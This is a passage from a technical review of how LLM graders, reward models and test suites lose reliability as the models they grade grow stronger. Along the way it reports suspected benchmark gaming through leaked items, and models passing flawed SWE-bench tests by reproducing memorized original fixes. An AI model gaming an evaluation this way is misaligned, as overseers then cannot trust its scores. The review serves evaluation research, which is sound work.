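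Lai and colleagues looked for this in graders that write out their reasoning before they choose. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the grader compares a sympathetic answer with a cold, clinical one. The grader correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer uses a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of a grader's correct verdicts whose stated reasons miss the real difference between the answers.

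The graders RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on a paired version of RewardBench 2, at 88.5% and 87.9%. But RRM-32B gave flawed reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. When each grader was used to train the same policy, the rewards rose steadily in both runs. Tests on other benchmarks showed that the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

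Across the graders that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the resulting policy was only 0.38. It rose to 0.92 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. The difference is large, but it comes from a handful of graders, so one collapse can dominate the correlation. The second figure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against human annotators, but a language model's written reasons may not be what decided its verdict.

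In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better, and looked only at the graders' verdicts. They noticed that in every math pair, the right answer put its result in a box and the wrong answer put its result under a heading, so a grader could have scored 100% on these pairs without reading any math. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in some cases, which showed that the graders were doing some of the math but also relying on the box.

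The changes also reordered the graders. Of the seven reward models that give each answer a numerical score, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes are deliberately adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, and a policy may never produce anything like them. Others are mild, such as paraphrasing, which alone took about 5 points off the chat accuracy of an ordinary reward model that the team had trained.

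Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. It scored 90.5% on the original chat items, three points below the ordinary reward model, but 82.6% on the altered items, where the ordinary model scored 78.3%. When they used each reward model to select a policy's answers or to train the policy, the answers produced with the paraphrase-trained model won more often, in up to 59% of comparisons. A team that relied on the original chat items would have picked the worse reward model. However, Llama 3 70B judged those comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so a check by people would be more convincing.

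### Better graders or a worn-out set?

A test set on which every grader scores near the top can't rank them, even if the scores are high because the graders have improved. To some extent they have. In Lai and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode gave flawed reasons for 3.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 27.4% for a small Qwen model. But a team with excellent graders may still need new items to choose between them.

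It is harder to tell how much of a rise in scores reflects better grading. One way is to collect new items by the same procedure as the old ones and see whether the scores hold. Wu and colleagues point out that many leading models have done worse when researchers did this for benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and ImageNet, a set of labeled pictures. A deliberately harder benchmark such as RewardBench 2 can't settle the question alone, because scores would fall on it even if the old scores had accurately reflected grading ability.

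It also helps to check whether graders that improve on one test set improve on others. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably come with higher scores on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or were trained on very similar data. Two graders can also tie on one set and differ widely on another, as JEV and GPT-6 Astra did on RewardBench and JudgeBench. This suggests that RewardBench doesn't measure whatever separates the two. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on RewardBench, below the 95.1% that INF-ORM reached in 2024. The two figures come from different samples of RewardBench, but few people would conclude that INF-ORM is the better judge.

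Even a new test set can fail to separate the strongest graders. *OSReward*, released in July 2026, tests graders of AI agents that operate a computer. The graders' accuracy spans about twenty points. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first at 89.7%, but a different model leads on balanced accuracy. *OSReward* describes its ranking as identifying "a top tier, not a best judge". A team could use the set to rule out a weak grader but not to choose among the strongest.

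### The dispute over Skywork-Reward-V2

The clearest disagreement about what high scores mean concerns the Skywork model in the last row of the table. It has only 8 billion parameters and scores an answer without writing out any reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained it on 26 million preference pairs that they had filtered with the help of human annotators and language models. They also trained it on pairs from a pool they had discarded, after switching which answer was marked as preferred. The model beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used.

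Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found this too good to be true. Wang, who has published datasets for training reward models, noted that the Skywork team hadn't released its data. The seven benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so he thought it unlikely that one model would lead by so much on all of them. He also wondered how such a small model could do so well on JudgeBench, where the strongest competitors reason at length before they answer.

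Wang tested it on JudgeBench, whose knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. The repetition has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. He removed the instruction and the repeated letters from all 154 items and ran five Skywork models again.

| Skywork model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
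| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| v0.1 Llama 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| v0.2 Llama 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The flagship lost a net 21 items, and its closest sibling lost 7. If no verdict changed from wrong to right, the difference between the two drops is about 2.8 standard errors, and any such changes would make that figure smaller. This is fairly good evidence that the flagship depended more on the familiar wording. Leaked test items would explain it, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) recounts that the team once removed 4,957 pairs from its earlier training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Training on public data written in a similar style would also explain it. Wang says only that the developers may have gamed the benchmarks.

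Some evidence points the other way. RewardBench 2 came out only a month before the Skywork paper and consists mostly of unpublished prompts, so it is the least likely of the seven benchmarks to have leaked. The flagship led there too, scoring 86.5% against 82.1% for the best competitor Liu and colleagues list. Wang had objected that the paper never tested whether the model helps train a policy, but the current version reports strong downstream results, and its appendix covers reinforcement learning and human evaluation.

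The size of the lead is more doubtful. On RewardBench 2, the flagship's error rate was 13.5%, about a quarter lower than the best competitor's 17.9%. On the older RM-Bench, its error rate was 4.0%, about three quarters lower than the best competitor's 16.1%. The proportion should vary somewhat between benchmarks, but this is the pattern we would expect to see if the model really were better than its rivals and the older test sets overstated its lead.

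Wang suggests keeping some benchmarks private, or training a common policy with each candidate grader and comparing the results. He expects the second option to be expensive. Keeping a test set private would make it much harder to train on its items, but they would still become easy as graders improved.

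## New kinds of answers and errors from stronger models

The argument that a trusted set goes stale depends on two assumptions, that a stronger policy's outputs differ in kind from the old policy's and that this difference changes the grader's error rates. Researchers can test both by running one grader on outputs from weaker and stronger policies that were not trained against it.

### Errors that are harder to catch

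*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a grader's error rates change with the strength of the model being graded. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 64 times and then graded a sample of all 15 models' answers. The questions included 2,347 math problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each question had a short, known answer, so the team could tell which responses were wrong. The graders saw only the question and the response, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

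Comparing the policies directly would be misleading because a weak policy makes mistakes on easy questions, while a strong one makes them mostly on hard questions. The team therefore measured specificity only on questions that every policy had answered wrongly at least once, and sensitivity on questions that every policy had answered correctly at least once. They drew one response per policy for each question, repeated the draw eight times, and averaged the results. Differences in specificity then reflect which policy made the mistake rather than the choice of questions.

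Specificity fell sharply as policies got stronger. On the same math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Specificity fell in all three subjects and for nearly every grader. Sensitivity was above 0.7 for most pairs of models and close to 1 for the strongest policies.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how strong models go wrong. A weak model tends to make surface mistakes, such as contradicting itself, while a strong one may overlook something early and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution looks sound. In one of their examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the probability that the sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B noted that one even and one odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and answered 100%. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction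 and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o forgot that both people might pick 2, which also gives an even sum, and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although its verdict on Llama's solution shows that it could solve the problem.

To test the explanation on a larger scale, the team had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong responses for three surface errors: contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Stronger policies made fewer of these errors. This supports the part of the explanation about policies, but it doesn't show how much graders depend on surface errors to catch wrong responses. A more direct test would take wrong responses from a single policy and compare how often graders catch those with surface errors and those without.

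*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers some support for the claim about graders. It tested how well people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find errors that researchers had inserted into reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. GPT-4o's mistake with the primes was also an omission. A reader can point to a contradiction in the text, but has to think of a missing case unprompted. The inserted errors were artificial, and the models' detection of omissions varied from run to run, so the rates may differ for errors that models make naturally. The people's results also matter for trusted sets, because experts who label a strong policy's outputs may miss more of its errors.

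Zhou and colleagues also found the fall in specificity with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, with the much larger Qwen3-235B, and with two other prompts, one of which told the grader to solve the problem first.

GPT-4o caught more of the weak policies' errors than Qwen2.5-7B did, but its lead shrank as the policies got stronger. On the language questions, both graders rejected fewer than half of the wrong responses from the strongest policy in the comparison, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the correct responses. A trusted set built from weak policies' outputs would have exaggerated GPT-4o's advantage.

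Lower specificity also reduces the gain from filtering. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points, about a quarter of the original difference, because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's errors.

### A weaker grader or a more lenient one

These results come from questions with short, checkable answers, whereas a proof or a legal memo can be partly right. The 15 models were mostly open models released in 2024 and 2025, and the frontier models of 2026 are far stronger than any of them.

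Mistakes in the answer keys may also account for part of the fall. If a key is wrong, a strong policy is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer. That answer then counts as an error, and so does a grader's decision to accept it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct. At that rate, bad keys could explain about 11 points of the 51-point fall in Qwen2.5-72B's specificity.

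It is less clear whether the graders lost some of their ability to tell right from wrong or only became more lenient. Suppose a grader gives each response a hidden score and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.75 standard deviations apart. A threshold that rejects 68% of the wrong responses then accepts 90% of the correct ones. If every score rises by the same amount until the threshold rejects only 17% of the wrong responses, it accepts 99.7% of the correct ones. Youden's J falls from 0.58 to 0.17, although the two groups are as far apart as before. The 90% is an assumption, but Zhou and colleagues found that specificity fell while sensitivity rose toward 1, which fits greater leniency as well as it fits a real loss of ability.

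Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separated the two possibilities for 19 reward models on a set of competition math problems. With one fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's errors. The reward models gave the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

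This comparison covered two older models from one family, and its result may not hold for larger jumps in ability. Even if it does, resetting the threshold requires labels showing which of the new policy's answers are correct, and the old trusted set doesn't contain them.

Iyengar also examined test suites, which have no threshold to reset, using programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval. A program counted as a false acceptance if it passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. The false acceptance rate rose with model ability (rank correlation 0.97), from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had reported the same relationship in 2024. The true rates may be lower, since the larger test sets can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of such programs on MBPP, a similar collection of programming tasks, which found that only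 about half were actually wrong.

### Graders that share the policy's mistakes

A grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the outputs as well as how strong that model is. Jin, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Verification Mirage* (2026) with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When each model checked its own answers in a fresh conversation, it accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

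That figure alone could mean that the models accept nearly everything. The team therefore collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model grade all of them, without telling it which model had written each answer. A statistical model separated three influences: how lenient each grader was in general, how convincing each model's errors were to graders in general, and whether the grader had written the answer itself. All six graders were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. For a grader that accepts half of the other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means accepting about 70% of its own comparable errors, and 8.53 means accepting about 90%.

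The graders may have been repeating their own mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan when it answers will probably misread it again when it checks. Hiding the proposed answer from the grader therefore doesn't fix the problem.

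The check worked better when the team reduced it to one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without knowing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The 71.0% figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because in a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

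In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in text, using 37 models and nine sets of tasks. Among the 21 post-trained models, those that solved more problems were more accurate graders overall. But they also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or closely related models, and slightly fewer of those from other model families. A team that upgrades its policy and its grader to the same new model may therefore get a grader that is good at catching other models' errors but not those of the policy it has to grade.

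Sharing a developer may also have contributed to the most striking figure from Zhou and colleagues, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and Llama-3.1-8B comes from another. This can't explain the whole pattern, because specificity also fell for graders from other developers. Pandit and colleagues also found that GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than with its own, so not every strong model favors its own errors.

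Wrong outputs from other models can therefore be a poor substitute for the policy's own errors in a trusted set, even if those models are as strong as the policy. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that pass an output through several checks, concludes that a grader's false acceptance rate must be measured on the policy's own errors, not on synthetic errors or those of a third model. The argument relies partly on Zhou and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent evidence for those results.

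### Frontier graders in 2026

There is less evidence on current frontier models, and it is less consistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong answers that pass a lightweight test suite. More capable models recognized these errors fairly well when a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had made them. When two models from frontier labs had made them, those two models and the best other grader in the study all recognized them poorly. This would be expected if the 2025 pattern extended to newer models, but the paper presents it as motivation for further work, not as a result.

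Which outputs are hard to grade seems to depend largely on the model doing the grading. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI agents' work meets written criteria. The three models' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict about code, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient about code and strict about facts and formatting in research.

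The older graders in Iyengar's data made the same errors much more often. About a third of 11,015 wrong math answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Short math answers may lead graders to the same errors more readily than long agent tasks do, or the newer graders may differ more from one another. If the low overlap in errors is typical of current graders, a new policy could raise one grader's error rate and leave another's unchanged, so a team couldn't assume that its old ranking of graders still held.

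*VerifierBench* (2026) fits least well with the view that graders are too lenient. It had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write programs that check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work, with specificity ranging from 79.2% to 96.3% and sensitivity from 21.1% to 70.2%. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. On tasks where an agent must put a system into a certain state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected all of the deliberately deceptive wrong solutions but accepted only 23.0% of the correct ones.

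These results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because *VerifierBench* doesn't compare weak policies with strong ones, and a program written in advance works differently from a model that reads each output. But they show that a team can't count on a frontier model to build graders that err on the lenient side. A program written in advance can also reject a correct solution because its author expected a different one.

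### Correct answers that the grader didn't expect

Zhou and colleagues measured high sensitivity, but only on questions that every policy, including one with just 2 billion parameters, had answered correctly at least once. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well graders recognize correct answers to questions that only a stronger policy can answer. Much of a stronger policy's value lies in those questions, and graders are less reliable on them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the graders in that study rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the questions and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

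The graders often solved a problem themselves and compared answers. In one example, a correct solution gave a probability of 1/3, and GPT-4o rejected it because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved this kind of mistake. A grader can therefore accept nearly all the correct outputs in an old trusted set and still reject many of the new policy's best answers.

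Programs that compare an answer with a key have a different weakness. They can reject a correct answer because of its form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, and that most of these correct responses had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, shows the problem in tests for computer code. A model gets a description of a bug and the project's code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they may contain assumptions about how a fix should look. OpenAI knew of this risk in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed sound.

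OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 problems in light of what newer models had produced. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any correct fix that lacked a function with that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description didn't specify. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests also checked two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

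The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a problem look hard, so a sample of hard-looking problems will contain a higher share of flawed ones than the full benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

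The tests had not changed since 2024, but their flaws affected the scores of stronger models more. Suppose the tests for 16.4% of the problems reject every correct fix, and a policy is equally likely to solve flawed and sound problems. If it can really solve 30% of them, false rejections make up about 7% of its recorded failures, and most people would overlook them. If it can really solve 95%, they make up about 76%. The tests' sensitivity is 83.6% in both cases, which is also the highest score a perfect policy could reach without guessing what the tests require. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which left little room below that limit.

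A model can still pass a flawed test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't call for, so they rejected some valid solutions. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that problem referred to the software release that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions in detail.

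The audit shows that three engineers per problem had failed to foresee correct fixes that models later wrote. It doesn't compare the fixes of weak and strong models, so it can't show that stronger models write more unusual ones. Still, experts can check a test only against solutions they know or can think of, and new kinds of correct solutions appear only when a model is good enough to write them.

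OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In eight months, frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter searched the public set for flaws, using the models' attempts as evidence, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the set. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% to be broken.

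The filter covered every public task, so OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% describes the benchmark better than the 59.4% figure describes SWE-bench Verified. The errors went in both directions. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and would accept incomplete fixes.

### Earlier experience with translation and summaries

Automatic scoring of translations and summaries had a similar problem before language models became graders. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (2019), Maxime Peyrard found that automatic metrics that agree about average summaries disagree strongly about very good ones. Researchers had validated those metrics mostly on average summaries. In a 2019 translation competition, automatic metrics agreed less with human ratings when the comparison included only the best systems.

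Later work gave a less alarming explanation for part of this. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that correlations between metrics and human judgments are unstable for any small group of systems, whether good or bad. Bhandari and colleagues (2020) repeated Peyrard's experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of quality, including the low end, probably because similar summaries are hard to rank. Weak agreement on the best systems is therefore poor evidence that a metric fails on good outputs.

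Tang and colleagues (2023) avoided this difficulty in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* by grouping summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. Much of the recent progress in detecting factual errors was on summaries by older models, and newer detectors had improved much less on summaries by models in use at the time.

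## Whether error rates measured on old outputs still hold for new ones

Because a grader's error rates can change with the policy, correcting a new policy's score with rates measured on old outputs can go wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to language models that grade other models. With θ for a policy's true accuracy, the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a grader accepts simplifies to

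share accepted = J · θ + 1 − specificity.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ J.

The team measures the share accepted by running the grader on as many new outputs as it likes. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from expert labels, and these estimates are usually the main source of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that accepts 30% of outputs, a 95% interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 labels, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of outputs.

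The correction doesn't work when the grader never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions, which flagged no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no flags, the formula puts the share of defects at zero or below, whatever the check's error rates are.

### What has to stay the same

Reusing old error rates is safe if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct, not on which model wrote it or how it is written. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are then the same for every model.

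Under this assumption, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the new policy is right more often than the old one. In the first example of a trusted set, the grader accepted 90 of 100 correct outputs and 30 of 100 wrong ones, so 75% of the outputs it accepted were correct. If a new policy is right 90% of the time, the same grader accepts 81 correct outputs and 3 wrong ones out of every 100, so 96% of the accepted outputs are correct. The 75% figure no longer holds, but the correction doesn't use it. It uses only the grader's error rates on correct outputs and on wrong ones, and neither has changed.

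Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation that held the test outputs at 50% correct and varied the labeled set from 25% to 75% correct. The correction stayed unbiased, while three other ways of using the labels did not. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) repeated the test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with a real judge and human preference labels. They propose a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to favor the correction. Its average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while their own method was off by as much as 14 points.

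A changed error mix, by contrast, changes the rates themselves. In the earlier example with three kinds of error, grader A's specificity fell from 0.926 to 0.658 when the policy began to make unsupported claims, although A treated each kind of error as before. Detecting such a change requires more than the grader's verdicts.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for as long as the correction has existed. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported it in 1978, when they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity differ between groups of patients. For example, severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is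 common typically detects a smaller share of the sick and clears a larger share of the healthy when doctors use it where the disease is rarer.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in graders as the models being graded got stronger, with a wrong output corresponding to the disease. So a change in the share of correct outputs is harmless by itself, but the error rates often change with it.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type may affect a judge differently in different datasets. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score and combining the results. This works for features visible in an unlabeled output, but not directly for kinds of error, because someone has to find an error before they can classify it.

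### A correction that makes the score worse

Suppose a grader's specificity falls from 0.68 on a team's old outputs to 0.17 on its new ones, as Zhou and colleagues found for one grader, but the team has measured only the first figure. For illustration, assume that the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 on both policies' outputs and that the new policy's true accuracy is 0.80.

The grader accepts

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.20 = 0.926,

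or 92.6% of the new outputs. With the old rates, the correction gives

(0.926 + 0.68 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.606 ÷ 0.63 = 0.96.

With the new specificity, it would give 0.096 ÷ 0.12 = 0.80, which is right.

The raw score was about 13 points too high, and the corrected score is 16 points too high. If the old policy was also right 80% of the time, its corrected score would be 80%, so the team would see a 16-point improvement even though accuracy hadn't changed.

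The confidence interval wouldn't show whether the error rates still hold for new outputs. With labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong old outputs, it would run from about 90% to 100%. Labeling more old outputs would only narrow it around 96%.

Sometimes the estimated accuracy is impossible, which suggests that the old error rates no longer hold. If sensitivity had risen to 0.99 on the new outputs, the grader would accept 95.8% of them, and the old rates would put the policy's accuracy at 101%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, so a team using their method should check the figure before the cutoff.

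### One set of labels for two models

Fiedler derives how far the correction goes wrong when its rates come from another model's outputs. If Δ means the rate on the new model's outputs minus the rate on the labeled ones, the bias is

(θ · Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) · Δspecificity) ÷ J,

where θ is the new model's true accuracy and J comes from the labeled outputs. In the worked example, this is 0.20 × 0.51 ÷ 0.63, or 16 points.

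The bias scales with 1/J, so a small mismatch in error rates causes a large error when the grader is weak. Suppose a policy is right half the time and the grader's specificity is 5 points lower on its outputs than on the labeled ones. The corrected score is then about 3 points too high if J is 0.8, and 12.5 points too high if J is 0.2. A different formula doesn't avoid this, because the measured gap between two models is J times the true gap, and any method that relies on shared error rates has to divide by J to recover it.

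Fiedler tested this by having two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. A judge read each answer's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration and used the labels for Qwen's answers to those questions to correct both models' scores. This imitates the situation of a team that has labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

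The results below are for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge. The intervals are for the difference between the models. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so subtracting one from another doesn't exactly give the reported difference.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Raw share accepted | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
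| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered, each model's own labels | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma 3 was the better model by about 5 points, but the raw scores showed it 13 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

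The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The difference was mostly in sensitivity, since the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The bias formula predicts that Gemma 3's corrected score would be about 46 points too low, and it was 52 points too low. Lower sensitivity caused this underestimate, whereas lower specificity made the corrected score too high in the worked example. Without labels on the new model's outputs, a team can't tell whether its corrected score will be too high or too low.

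A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. This suggests that something in Gemma 3's answers caused the rejections, rather than something specific to one judge.

The estimate for Qwen was 14 points too low, even though the error rates came from labels on Qwen's own answers. Those rates imply that the judge should have accepted about 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it accepted 82.6%. A 5-point gap like this can arise by chance between two random parts of one question set, but the correction divides it by J, which was 0.38 for Qwen, and so produces a 14-point error. For Gemma 3, with a J of 0.09, the interval based on labels for its own answers ran from 0 to 1.

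### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference starts from the labels instead of the grader's score. Experts label a random sample of the new model's own outputs, and the grader scores both that sample and a much larger unlabeled one. The version that Fiedler tests, PPI++, estimates accuracy as

share correct in the labeled sample + λ · (share accepted in the large sample − share accepted in the labeled sample).

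The second term adjusts for chance differences between the labeled outputs and the rest. If the grader accepts more of the labeled outputs, they were probably slightly easier, so the term lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the grader is. As J approaches zero, so does λ, leaving only the expert labels, so the method never divides by a small J.

Suppose experts label 200 outputs from the new policy in the worked example and find 162 correct, or 81%. The grader accepts 94% of those 200 and 92.6% of the large sample. The best weight for the difference between these two rates is about 0.28, so the estimate is 0.81 + 0.28 × (0.926 − 0.94), or 80.6%.

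With a J of 0.12, the grader reduces the estimate's variance by only about 3% compared with using the expert labels alone. If J had stayed at 0.63, the reduction would have been about 44%. A change of policy can therefore leave the estimate valid while removing most of the grader's benefit.

In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but estimated its lead at 15 points when the true lead was 5. The interval started at 5.9 points, just above the true value. Doubling the number of labels gave an estimate of 14 points and a narrower interval that missed the true value by more. With a J of 0.09, the estimate for Gemma 3 depends almost entirely on its accuracy on the labeled questions, and it seems to have done somewhat better on those than on the rest. Fiedler used a single random split, so the error may be due to bad luck rather than a flaw in the method.

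Fiedler also compared the two models in math, law and engineering, with two judges per subject. Only two of the eight intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference, no more than with the raw scores. With the same total number of labels, seven of the eight PPI++ intervals contained it. These eight cases involve only two models, so they don't show how often reuse fails in general.

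Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered estimates are biased when the labeled outputs and the new ones differ in their share of correct answers. That objection applies to labels carried over from an old policy, but not to labels from a random sample of the new policy's own outputs, as in Fiedler's comparison. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that PPI++ and a related method also have lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, especially when the judge is close to guessing, but it leaves shifts between the labeled and new outputs to future work.

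### The case for reuse

PPI++ gives up the savings that make reuse appealing, since each new model needs labels of its own.

Reusing old error rates is much safer when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, for a J of 0.84. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two humans, which the labeled set didn't contain. It calls the use of the same rates for those pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". If specificity on the human pairs was actually 0.95 and few of them were similar, the estimated share of similar pairs would be about 2 points too high. That error matters if the share is only a few percent, but it is much smaller than the 52-point error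 in biology.

Reusing old error rates can also preserve the ranking of new models that resemble one another. Suppose two new policies differ by 10 points in true accuracy, and the grader from the worked example has the same new error rates on both. Using the old rates would greatly overestimate both policies' accuracy and shrink the estimated gap to about 2 points, but the better policy would still rank first if the samples were large enough to detect that gap.

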